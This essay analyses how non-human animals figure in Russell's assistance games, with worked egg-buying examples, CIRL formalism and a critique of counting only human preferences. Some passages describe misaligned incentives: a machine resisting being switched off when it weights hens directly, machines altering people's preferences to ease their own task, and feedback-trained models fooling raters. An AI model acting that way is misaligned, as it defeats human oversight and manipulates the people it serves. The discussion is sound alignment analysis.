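# Non-human animals in assistance games and human-compatible AI

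## What an assistance game is and where animals enter it

Human-compatible AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Such a machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. The mathematical model behind the approach is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximize a payoff that it must learn from the person it helps.

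A machine that follows this design takes account of non-human animals ("animals" for short), such as hens or wild salmon, only to the extent that humans care what happens to them. Russell has defended this arrangement, and philosophers and AI researchers have criticized it. Judging the dispute requires some knowledge of how the design works and of the design Russell wants it to replace.

### The standard model

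Since the middle of the twentieth century, most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine looks for actions likely to achieve it. For example, a route planner minimizes travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximizes the total reward its programmers have defined. Under this model, a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it achieves its objective, whatever that objective is.

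In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this a mistake and attributes the problem to the people who write the objectives. The objective in Go is simple and complete, but he argues that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of writing one down completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a faulty objective more effectively. In an example from his textbook with Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The same fault could be disastrous in a very capable machine, which would have reason to gather resources and to block interference, since it would achieve nothing if someone switched it off.

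The standard model had one advantage for animals, at least in theory, because a designer who writes an objective by hand can include animals in it. Russell drops the handwritten objective for reasons unrelated to animals, so the designer can no longer include them this way.

### Three principles

In its place Russell puts three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

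1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. These preferences rank whole courses that the world might take, so they reflect a liking for tea over coffee, but also a wish for one's children to do well or for salmon to be in the river a century after one's own death. Human preferences therefore include more than self-interest, and the design has room for as much concern about animals as people actually have.

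Russell defines "behaviour" nearly as broadly, counting choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he adds books. He says a machine could form a general picture of human preferences by reading, then refine it for each person it deals with, for instance after learning that someone is vegan. Concern for animals enters this example as a fact about the person.

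Inverse reinforcement learning is the technique for inferring preferences from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour, while the inverse technique looks for the reward that would explain the behaviour observed. In Russell's example, a man at a cash machine presses some buttons and takes the notes, and an onlooker concludes that he wanted money. If the man then steps back and does it all again, and a camera comes into view, the onlooker concludes instead that he is acting in a film. The Bayesian version of the technique revises its conclusions in the same way, by assigning prior probabilities to possible rewards and updating them after each observation.

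*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the assistance game under that older name, identifies two flaws that keep inverse reinforcement learning alone from producing a helpful machine. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning and adopts the reward it infers will want coffee for itself instead of bringing it to them. This is easy to repair by making the human's reward the robot's fixed objective, so that only the robot's estimate of that reward changes. The second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently and as if nobody were watching, whereas people who want help explain, exaggerate and show where the spare coffee is.

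### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game as a game between two players, a human H and a robot R, with identical payoffs.

| Element | Definition | In a household that buys eggs |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is in the fridge, the shop and the hen house |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Shopping, cooking, giving orders; buying one carton or another |
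| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How purchases change the fridge and, slightly, the demand for cages |
| Θ | The possible values of a parameter θ, which only the human observes | How much the householder cares about hens, relative to money |
| R | The payoff, a function of the state, both actions and θ | The worth of a purchase to the householder |
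| P₀ | A probability distribution over the starting state and θ, common to both players | What the robot assumes about householders in general |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less next month's eggs count than today's |

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, act, and receive the same payoff R, and T determines the probability of each possible next state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected value of the discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

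The robot and the human receive the same payoff, so the robot cannot do well in the game while the human does badly. The robot doesn't know θ, so it can gain from watching the human, asking questions and accepting correction. In a variant called the off-switch game, it can also gain from letting the human turn it off. This readiness to ask, accept correction and be switched off is usually called deference. Designers don't program it in separately, because it follows from the robot's uncertainty about θ.

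Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can discard the history of play if it keeps its current belief about θ. When it will receive no further evidence about θ, its best policy is to act as though θ equalled its average value under that belief.

### One round with a carton of eggs

Suppose a shop sells eggs from caged hens at $3 a carton and free-range eggs at $5. Let θ be the value to the householder, in dollars, of the hens living outdoors. The caged carton then has a payoff of −3 and the free-range carton a payoff of θ − 5, so free-range is the right purchase whenever θ is above 2. For simplicity, let θ be either 0 or 4, and suppose the robot's prior assigns probability 0.6 to 0 and 0.4 to 4.

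With no evidence beyond the prior, the average θ is 1.6. Free-range eggs then have an expected payoff of −3.4, which is worse than the −3 for caged eggs, so the robot buys caged eggs.

Now the householder acts first. On Saturday she buys free-range eggs herself. The robot might assume that people with θ = 4 do this nine times in ten and people with θ = 0 do it two times in ten, perhaps because the cheap cartons have sold out. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, giving 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that θ is 4 rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the average θ rises to 3. Free-range eggs now have an expected payoff of −2, compared with −3 for the cheap ones, so the robot buys free-range on Monday.

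It could also have asked her before Saturday. If she answered truthfully, it would buy caged eggs in the 60 per cent of cases where θ is 0 and free-range eggs in the rest, for an expected payoff of −2.2. That is 0.8 better than buying caged eggs without asking, so the question is worth asking if being asked bothers her less than losing 80 cents would.

A householder who knows that the robot is watching may also shop differently, to teach it what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, she would make two staples when working alone, for a value of 1.02. But a robot that takes her behaviour at face value would infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead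 makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

### Where the hens are

An animal could appear in an assistance game as part of the environment, as a term in a human's payoff, or as a party with its own payoff.

As part of the environment, the hens belong to the state S, and T describes how they respond to what the players do. The robot may need an accurate model of them to plan well. Animals in this role can still matter as a means to what the human wants, as bees do when they pollinate the garden. If θ is 0 in the egg example, this is the hens' only role, and their suffering doesn't affect which carton the robot buys, even if it can predict that suffering in detail.

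When θ is 4, the householder's payoff also depends on how the hens are housed, so their housing affects what the robot buys. An animal's welfare has *indirect weight* when it influences the machine's objective because some humans care about it. The amount of weight depends on who those humans are, so the same hens in the same condition could count for more or less with a different householder.

To make the hens a party to the game, one would have to give them their own payoff function and hidden parameter, and specify how the robot should combine their payoff with the householder's. Their welfare would then have *direct weight*, meaning that it would influence the robot's objective regardless of how any human felt about it. The standard game doesn't allow this, because it contains one Θ and one R, and both belong to the human. An animal can appear only in the environment and in the human's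 payoff. This restriction comes as much from how the game is interpreted as from its mathematics. The 2016 definition calls H a "human or principal". A principal is a party whose preferences the machine is meant to satisfy, and nothing in the symbols requires it to be human. Researchers have also defined games with several principals, although they had several people in mind.

A being has *standing* if the designers of an AI system include its interests or values in the system's objective. In the egg game, the householder has standing but the hens do not. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Because standing depends on a system's design rather than on ethics, a moral patient can lack it, and most critics of Russell's design say that animals are moral patients without standing. *Speciesism* is unjustifiably giving beings worse treatment or consideration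 because of their species, so a designer with a good reason for counting only humans would not be guilty of it.

The distinction between direct and indirect concern for animals is much older than AI. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) cites the argument, familiar from Immanuel Kant, that people should not be cruel to animals because cruelty weakens their compassion for other people. This argument gives animals some protection without treating them as mattering for their own sake. The debate is recent in AI ethics, where the same paper found only five earlier works that argued for extending the field's moral concern to animals.

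### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Language models usually learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than through assistance games. The model produces pairs of answers, human raters pick the one they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of this method compared with an assistance game. The model's score depends on what raters approve of, so an answer that fools them scores as well as one that helps them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden θ, so fooling the human doesn't increase it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also rewards good single replies, which discourages the model from asking clarifying questions.

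The two methods treat animals more similarly than this suggests, since neither gives them direct weight. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports an argument by Tse and colleagues that feedback training and related methods disregard most moral patients in existence because they fail to register animals at all. "At all" is too strong if raters mark down answers that are callous about animals, since their ratings then give animals some indirect weight.

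For years assistance games were too hard to solve at any useful size. The robot has to plan under uncertainty about θ, which takes a lot of computation, and it needs a realistic model of how people act. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in an environment based on Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Their algorithm learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert saved about four actions. Real participants rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for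 a human expert. The study did not include full feedback training, which is poorly suited to a game of this kind, so the case against that method still rests on argument rather than experiment.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, presents the first efficient learning methods for these games that come with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds of a simple game, the human and assistant together are guaranteed nearly 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best total payoff that any fixed pair of policies could have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

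Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a flaw in plain inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, a robot helps a person build one of two block shapes. A sideways move fits both shapes and an upward move fits only one, so a person who wants the other shape cannot prove it with any move. If the robot initially gives that shape a probability below one-third, it will build the wrong one whatever she does. A robot that reads her move as a deliberate signal avoids this problem. A machine that begins with a low estimate of someone's concern for animals might be equally hard to correct.

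*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models. Much as in the egg example, the model estimates whether the answer to a question would improve its next action enough to justify asking. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask them, which satisfied 44 per cent. Another language model simulated the users.

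*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to θ. If some human values are truly incommensurable, the utility function that the machine is trying to estimate does not exist. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the assistance game but drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. They prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently the next time. For example, a shopper may be unable to say how many dollars a hen's freedom is worth, and a robot that assumes there is a single number would treat her inconsistent choices as errors.

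All of these experiments concern what a person wants for herself: a house, a block shape, an answer, or a household task done her way. None tests whether a machine can infer how much she cares about someone else's welfare, and indirect weight depends on the machine's ability to do so.

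## Why Russell counts only human preferences

The dependence of animals on human concern is no oversight. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, raises the question himself, just after stating the principle that a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. He asks whether the principle should also cover the preferences of animals, and possibly of plants. His answer takes up about a page of chapter 7 and one endnote, and it has six premises:

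1. Benefit is always benefit to someone in particular, and these machines exist to benefit humans "rather than to, say, cockroaches".
2. Whether to include animals' preferences deserves debate, but the outcome probably won't have much effect on the path of AI.
3. Human preferences already include terms for the well-being of animals.
4. Anyone who wants machines to heed animals' own preferences on top of this is asking for machines whose concern for animals exceeds people's own, and Russell calls that "a difficult position to sustain".
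5. Short-sighted decisions, which hurt people as well, often cause the harm that animals suffer, so machines that look further ahead would help animals anyway.
6. If people come to care more about animals, machines will adapt.

Russell was more open about his own sympathies in his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that people probably give animals too little moral weight, and that this is changing as more people become vegetarian or vegan because of the way farms treat animals. So he isn't defending the present treatment of animals when he objects to building the correction into the machine.

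### Benefit to whom

Russell is right that nobody can build a machine that is simply beneficial, because what is good for a cockroach may be bad for the person who shares a kitchen with it. But this shows only that designers must choose whom the machine should benefit. They could choose humans, cockroaches, or humans and hens together. The mathematics also leaves this choice open. Discussing *Human Compatible* on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell described a coupled system with a machine on one side and, on the other, humans or "any entity that wants a machine to do something good for it".

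The premise about the path of AI is plausible if it concerns research, because researchers have to work out how machines can infer preferences and stay open to correction whether or not the objective includes animals. It is much less plausible as a claim about what the machines will do once they are running. A capable machine might plan farms or route roads, and a small change in the weight given to animals' interests can reverse such decisions.

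Russell also argues in the endnote that giving every living animal's preferences the same weight as a person's would be catastrophic, because Antarctic krill outnumber people by fifty thousand to one. This is a good argument against equal weight, but not against a small weight. If each krill's preferences counted a millionth as much as a person's, the fifty thousand krill for each person would together count for a twentieth of a person.

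Russell gives a reason for weighting humans and animals unequally. In chapter 9 he discusses the utility monster, Robert Nozick's imaginary person whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than anyone else's. Russell remarks that all humans are in a sense utility monsters compared with rats, which is why rats get little consideration in public policy. If he is right, a rat should count for little, but some other reason would be needed to show that it should count for nothing in its own right.

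### How much human concern is worth to a hen

Human preferences do include terms for animals, so the question is how large those terms are. Let wᵢ be the welfare of person i and wₐ the welfare of an animal. The person's *concern coefficient*, cᵢ, says how much she values the animal's welfare compared with her own. Her overall utility is then

wᵢ + cᵢwₐ

and a machine that adds up the utilities of n people maximizes

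(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) + Cwₐ, where C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

C is the animal's indirect weight. If designers also give the animal a direct weight m, its total weight is m + C.

In a village of 100 people and one hen, suppose five villagers care about the hen, each with a coefficient of 0.02, and the other 95 don't, so C is 0.1. A cage would lower the hen's welfare by 1 and save each villager the equivalent of 0.002, or 0.2 in total. The five would prefer no cage, because each would lose 0.02 from the hen's lower welfare and save only 0.002. But their combined net loss is 0.09, while the other villagers gain 0.19, so the machine builds the cage for a net gain of 0.1. It would leave the hen outside if it also gave her welfare a direct weight above 0.1.

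The hen in this village ends up in a cage even though human preferences include a term for her well-being. A single villager who valued the hen's welfare as highly as their own would have a coefficient of 1, which would be enough to keep her out. Very slight concern can have the same effect if enough people share it. Suppose all eight billion people heard about the hen, and each cared about her at a little over one eighty-billionth of the rate at which they care about themselves. Together they would add just over 0.1 to C, which would also keep her out of the cage. By the same arithmetic, a stranded whale that received worldwide news coverage could easily outweigh a person.

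Farm animals are in a worse position than the whale because people's concern is divided among so many of them. Suppose there are eight billion people and eight billion hens, and each person gives a weight of 0.02 to hens as a whole, however many hens there are. Each person's coefficient for any one hen is then 0.02 divided by eight billion. Across all eight billion people, the coefficients for that hen add up to 0.02, a tenth of what the hen in the village needs.

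The coefficient C is the rate at which someone would give up her own welfare for an animal's, so kind words about hens don't always count toward it. Russell told 80,000 Hours that concern isn't really concern if it costs nothing. If people want chickens to roam free and live out their natural lives, he said, they may have to pay $22 for a dozen eggs.

Russell discusses two complications in people's concern for one another that could make C smaller still. One is that some economists explain altruism as a way of getting a "warm glow", the good feeling of having helped. If the five villagers want that feeling more than they want the hen to do well, a cheerful picture on the egg box would satisfy them, and the machine would have no reason to change the cage.

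The other complication is malice. One villager who enjoys the hen's distress, with a coefficient of −0.1, would cancel out the five who pity her. Russell would have designers disregard such preferences when they are directed at people. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. But both state the rule for people. Unless designers extend it to animals, C could fall below zero, and a machine would then have a reason to make the hen suffer even when that saved nobody any money.

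### Alice, Bob and a hermit

Russell's argument rests mainly on the claim that machines would have to care more about animals than humans do, but his own model of people who care about one another casts doubt on that claim. In the model, which appears in chapter 9, Alice's utility is her own welfare plus Bob's welfare multiplied by a "caring factor" (the same thing as a concern coefficient). Bob's utility has the same form, and the machine maximizes the sum of the two utilities.

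Bob's welfare therefore enters the sum twice, once at full weight because it is his and again in proportion to Alice's concern for him. If her coefficient is 0.5, his total weight is 1.5. If she cares nothing for him, his weight is still 1, and Russell expects the machine to protect him from the worst she might do. A hen in the same model gets only the weight that comes from people's concern for it, and the dispute is about whether it should also get a weight of 1 in its own right, as Bob does.

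Suppose one of the villagers is a hermit whom nobody else cares about. If machines should never care more about someone than other people do, the hermit's weight should be 0, which is less than the hen's. Russell gives him a weight of 1, because he adopts, at least provisionally, the rule of treating everyone equally. He is therefore willing to build machines that care more about the hermit than the rest of humanity does.

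One could reply that humanity does care about the hermit, since he is human and cares about himself. But the hen also prefers some conditions to others, and Russell himself refers to animals' preferences. The reply works only if the hermit's concern for himself counts and the hen's doesn't, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Chapter 9 contains two more cases of the same kind. In one, Russell considers and rejects robots that are loyal only to their owners. If an owner is indifferent to other people, her robot will push into queues for her and walk past a man having a heart attack so that her ice cream doesn't melt. He doubts that laws would help, because a clever machine would find loopholes or avoid detection. Strangers would have only as much weight as the owner chose to give them. Russell finds that intolerable for strangers, but his own design treats animals the same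 way, giving them only as much weight as humans choose to.

In the other case, the robot weighs everyone's preferences equally, and it leaves Harriet without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. This robot plainly cares more about Somalis than Harriet does. Russell objects that nobody would buy it. He suggests that robots might owe their owners some extra loyalty, or that society might pay Harriet for the use of her robot. He doesn't say it is wrong for a machine to care more about Somalis than its owner does.

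Russell put the argument about animals more strongly to 80,000 Hours. He asked what moral obligation anyone has to build machines that do what they don't want, and added that it isn't even logical to want a machine to do what you don't want done. For a single person this is close to a tautology, and a Harriet who accepted it would buy the loyal robot. But applied to humanity as a whole, it assumes that humanity wants one thing. The villagers are split five to 95 over the hen, so whatever the machine does, some of them won't want it.

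People also sometimes want to be held to a standard that they expect to miss. Russell retells the legend of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Similarly, a village might vote for machines that protect hens more reliably than the villagers do when they shop. Russell could answer that such a vote expresses the villagers' preferences, so the machines would still be doing what people want. That seems right, but it means that giving hens direct weight isn't illogical, because people can want and choose it.

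### Counting the hen twice

In the endnote, Russell makes a separate argument. He writes that if designers add a term for animals directly to the machine's objective, and weight it to match how much people care about animals, the result will be the same as if the machine counted animals only through people's concern for them. This is correct if the new term replaces the villagers' concern, since the hen's weight is 0.1 either way. If the designers add the term and keep the villagers' concern, her weight becomes 0.2. An opponent of direct weight can call this double counting, because the hen's welfare was already in the objective through the five villagers who care about it.

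The hen would indeed count twice, but people also count more than once. Bob counts once for himself and again through anyone who is fond of him. Russell knows this has odd results. If Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, her welfare counts through both of them and his only through himself, so he will typically end up with less welfare than she does. Russell thinks Bob would be at peace with this, and gives the example of Alice being Bob's newborn daughter.

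Anyone who finds the result unfair can exclude all preferences about other individuals and count each person's own welfare once, which gives popular and unpopular people the same weight. The hen then loses her indirect weight, as everyone else does, and counts only if she is given direct weight, in which case she counts exactly once. The table compares the possible rules for the hermit, the hen, and a villager whose neighbour cares about him with a coefficient of 0.5.

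| Rule | Villager with a friend | Hermit | Hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare counts for humans only, plus others' concern (Russell) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Others' concern alone, for everybody | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Own welfare alone, for humans only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Own welfare counts for everybody, plus others' concern | 1.5 | 1 | m + 0.1 |

The objection therefore can't justify Russell's arrangement. If double counting is a mistake, it is also a mistake for Bob, and correcting it removes the only weight the hen had.

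### What might set animals apart

Russell needs a further reason to give the hermit a starting weight of 1 and the hen a starting weight of 0. It can't be that humans build the machines and pay for them, because the hermit has done neither. Nor have people who are not yet born, and Russell thinks machines must take their preferences into account, though he leaves open how. Basing weight on payment would also favour customers over everyone else. Russell does suggest that Harriet's robot might owe her loyalty in proportion to its price, but this would be added to the weight that everybody has.

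A better reason is that the machines act on behalf of humans, an idea that a theorem of Harsanyi's makes precise. Harsanyi proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an agent acting for a population must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He also argued that an impersonal agent should weight them all equally. One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every member of the population is.

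Suppose the hen would like a perch, the perch would cost nothing, and no villager cares either way. Under Harsanyi's assumption, an agent acting for the villagers must also be indifferent. An agent that gave the hen any direct weight would install the perch and so violate the assumption. In this sense, a machine with direct concern for animals is no longer acting purely on behalf of humans. But the theorem takes the population as given. If the hen is a member and has a utility function of the kind the theorem requires, the same proof includes her utility in the sum. If only humans are members, the machine has no reason to give her the perch, even though it costs nothing.

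Consent is a related reason. People can accept or refuse the machines they live with, and hens can't. This gives designers a strong practical reason to seek people's agreement before releasing a powerful system. But infants can't consent either, and few people would conclude that infants should count only as much as adults like them. Requiring human consent also settles only who decides, and those people could still choose to give animals direct weight.

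The most serious reason to count only human preferences is to keep machines under human control. Control is the subject of the whole book, but Russell doesn't give this reason in his passage on animals. The only objective of a machine in an assistance game is to satisfy people's preferences, so it treats an order to stop as evidence that it was about to make a mistake. If the machine also gives direct weight to animals, it may no longer treat the order that way.

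Suppose the hen is already in her cage and the machine gives her a direct weight of 0.3. If the machine opened the cage, the villagers would lose 0.2 and regain 0.1 through the concern of the five. The village as a whole would lose 0.1, so it would have reason to stop the machine. But the machine's objective also includes the hen's 0.3. Under that objective, opening the cage is worth 0.2 and waiting for permission that won't come is worth nothing. The machine therefore has an incentive to keep people from switching it off, which is the behaviour that Russell's design is supposed to prevent.

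Similarly, a machine that protects Bob from Alice can't let Alice switch it off whenever she likes. But Alice, Bob and everyone else could in principle share control of the switch, which hens can't do, and the machine's objective would be the sum of what those people want. This difference between the hermit and the hen is the best reason available for not giving animals' interests direct weight in the objectives of powerful machines, at least until designers know how to combine that weight with deference to people.

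The strength of this reason depends on where m comes from. If m is a fixed constant, the machine has the incentive just described. If the machine treats m as a number that people chose and may revise, an order to stop is evidence that they want m to be lower, so the machine still has an incentive to obey. The hens would then be protected only as long as people wanted them to be.

Concern about control doesn't favour humans in every respect. Russell calls the danger facing humanity the gorilla problem. 80,000 Hours explains it by pointing out that gorillas' habitat and existence depend on the moods of a more intelligent species. Russell's design is meant to keep humans from depending on machines in the same way. Animals would still depend on humans in this way, and humans would now have very capable machines to carry out their wishes.

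In the same interview, Russell treated machines with feelings differently. He said that if AI systems really had subjective experience, and if keeping control of them meant inflicting unlimited suffering, people might have to abandon the enterprise altogether. The machines' suffering could therefore be enough to stop the project, whereas a hen's suffering counts in his approach only as much as people mind it. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that in both cases he was expressing his own preference as a human, but then the machines' protection would also depend on how many people shared that preference.

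Russell's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested a machine that works out what is morally right and does it. Russell replied that he doesn't believe in an objective moral truth, and that a machine optimizing one would almost certainly be catastrophic for people. A truth that held for every species on every planet might give human benefit weight only in the seventeenth decimal place. That is a good reason not to build such a machine. However, designers can give a hen a weight of 0.3 without a theory of moral truth, just as Russell can give the hermit a weight of 1 without one. He already makes moral choices of this kind when he weights all people equally and when he excludes malice, an exclusion he describes as a cautious thumb on the scales of justice.

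### Foresight and changing attitudes

Machines that give animals no direct weight might still benefit them by making people less short-sighted. Russell told 80,000 Hours that it is important to distinguish what people do from what they prefer. Nobody prefers an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for the next few centuries, but people keep burning fossil fuels, which leads in that direction. He thinks that exploiting animals is also against humanity's long-term interest, and that AI systems could help people notice the discrepancy.

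This is plausible for many wild animals, because the salmon and the people who fish for them both lose when a river dies. It is harder to apply to the hen, because the villagers' saving of 0.2 could already take account of every long-run harm the cage will do them, including disease. In that case, a machine with perfect foresight would still build the cage. Foresight prevents the harms that people would later regret for their own sake or for the sake of animals they already care about. Whether battery cages are among those harms is an empirical question, and Russell gives no figures for it.

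Russell puts more hope in changing attitudes. He told 80,000 Hours that in eighteenth-century stories, men who land on an unexplored island shoot the first animal they see. In nineteenth-century stories they sometimes do, and by the twentieth century shooting it no longer seems the obvious thing to do. In the book, he recalls the gladiators and slaves of ancient Rome and says that future generations might find present attitudes to the well-being of animals utterly repulsive. He therefore wants machines to learn the current preferences of the people alive at the time, rather than work from a list somebody drew up long before.

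This is an advantage over writing animals into the objective by hand. If designers in 1800 had permanently fixed the weight given to animals, they would surely have set it very low. Along these lines, Wiblin proposed that people first improve their own preferences and AI then carry them out, and Russell agreed.

The hens alive in the meantime get little from it. Suppose C in the village rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 over forty years. The cage stops being worth building when C reaches 0.2, which takes twenty years, and every hen until then lives in a cage. Preferences can also shift the other way. If the five villagers die and nobody takes up their concern, C drops to 0, and the machine adapts to that just as it would to a rise.

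The machine might also help cause this change. Russell warns that an intelligent machine has a reason to alter people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he believes that social media algorithms have already done this to their users' political preferences. In the village, the cage yields a total gain of 0.1 while five people care about the hen, and 0.2 if nobody does. A machine that simply maximized the villagers' satisfaction could therefore double the gain by persuading the five to stop caring about the hen.

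As a safeguard, Russell tentatively proposes that machines learn which ways of changing preferences people find acceptable. His examples include travelling widely and exploring a range of moral traditions, which don't push preferences in a direction chosen beforehand. He also considers deliberately improving preferences through social and educational reforms that raise what he calls the coefficient of altruism, perhaps with the help of machines. He finds this idea tempting but advises extreme caution. If machines follow that advice, they will do little to increase concern for animals, and the increase that his answer relies on will have to come from people.

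## What a machine learns about animals from human behaviour

An animal's indirect weight depends on how much people care about it, which a machine can't observe directly. Under Russell's third principle, the machine has to estimate that concern from people's behaviour. If the five villagers who care about the hen never show it in what they do, the machine will act as though nobody in the village cares about the hen.

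### From a purchase to an estimate

People sometimes choose things they don't want, so a machine needs a model of human error before it can learn anything from a choice. The usual model is called Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. In between, she often makes small mistakes and rarely makes costly ones, because the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility.

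In the egg example, a free-range carton costs $2 more than a caged one. If having the hens outdoors is worth $4 to the householder (θ = 4), the free-range carton is better for her by $2. With β = 1, she buys the caged carton by mistake about 12 per cent of the time. If θ is 0, the caged carton is better for her by $2, and she buys it about 88 per cent of the time.

This model treats mistakes as random. But a shopper who cares about hens may buy caged eggs every week because she is in a hurry or because the picture of a meadow on the box misleads her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the model because people depart from their best choice in systematic ways.

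Suppose people who care about hens buy caged eggs 60 per cent of the time, and people who don't care buy them 90 per cent of the time. The machine starts with a 0.5 probability that a new householder cares, then sees her buy one carton of caged eggs. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the probability that she cares falls to 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. Later she votes to ban cages. If 90 per cent of people who care vote that way, and 40 per cent of people who don't, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the probability rises to 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6.

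A second machine sees the same purchase and the same vote, but wrongly assumes that people who care buy caged eggs only 10 per cent of the time, close to the noisy-choice model's prediction.

| Evidence | Probability that she cares, with the right error rate | With the wrong error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One caged carton | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| One caged carton, then a vote for the ban | 0.6 | 0.2 |
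| Ten cartons instead, six caged and four free-range | 0.96 | 0.01 |

If θ must be either 4 or 0, a machine should buy free-range eggs whenever the probability that she cares is above 0.5. After the vote, the first machine buys free-range eggs and the second buys caged ones.

The last row shows that more evidence can make the second machine worse. Someone who cares would be expected to buy about six caged cartons in ten, so the first machine becomes nearly certain that she cares, while the second puts the probability at only 0.01. Asking her could gain her $2 if she does care, but at that probability the expected gain is about two cents, so the second machine has little reason to check.

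In the Preposterous Universe interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell said that Bayesian inference reaches certainty only when it is correct, provided that the prior is broad enough to include every possible structure of human preferences. He called such a prior a tall order. The second machine's prior included the householder's preferences, but its model left out the way she makes mistakes. The machine therefore has to allow for a broad range of human errors as well as preferences.

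### Learning the errors too

Machines might be able to learn people's typical mistakes from the same data, but a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from her actions in a simple grid world. Human observers explained the same actions in different ways, and the program could reproduce that range of explanations. Buying eggs from caged hens is just as ambiguous. The shopper may not care about the hens, may believe the picture on the box, or may give in to the low price and regret it afterwards.

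Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a more worrying result from Armstrong and Mindermann. Even a machine that favours simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people try to get what they least want. If that were true, buying eggs from caged hens would show how much the shopper cares about hens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A machine would then give more weight to decisions that people reach after longer thought. This would probably favour the vote over the purchase, since few people think for long about which eggs to buy.

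### What people say, buy and vote for

People do not always shop the way they vote on animal welfare. About 63 per cent of California voters supported measures to restrict hen cages in both 2008 and 2018, and about 78 per cent of Massachusetts voters supported a similar measure in 2016. Yet in 2008 fewer than one in ten eggs sold in the United States came from cage-free hens. Unless Californians shopped very differently from other Americans, many who voted for the restrictions must have been buying caged eggs. Voters also sometimes reject protections for animals. In 2022, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters opposed a ban on factory farming.

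Surveys of willingness to pay fall somewhere between votes and purchases. *Citizens, Consumers and Farm Animal Welfare* (Clark et al., 2017) combined 54 studies and found that people would pay a small premium for better treatment of farm animals. Such studies usually ask people what they would pay without charging them, so they probably overstate the premium.

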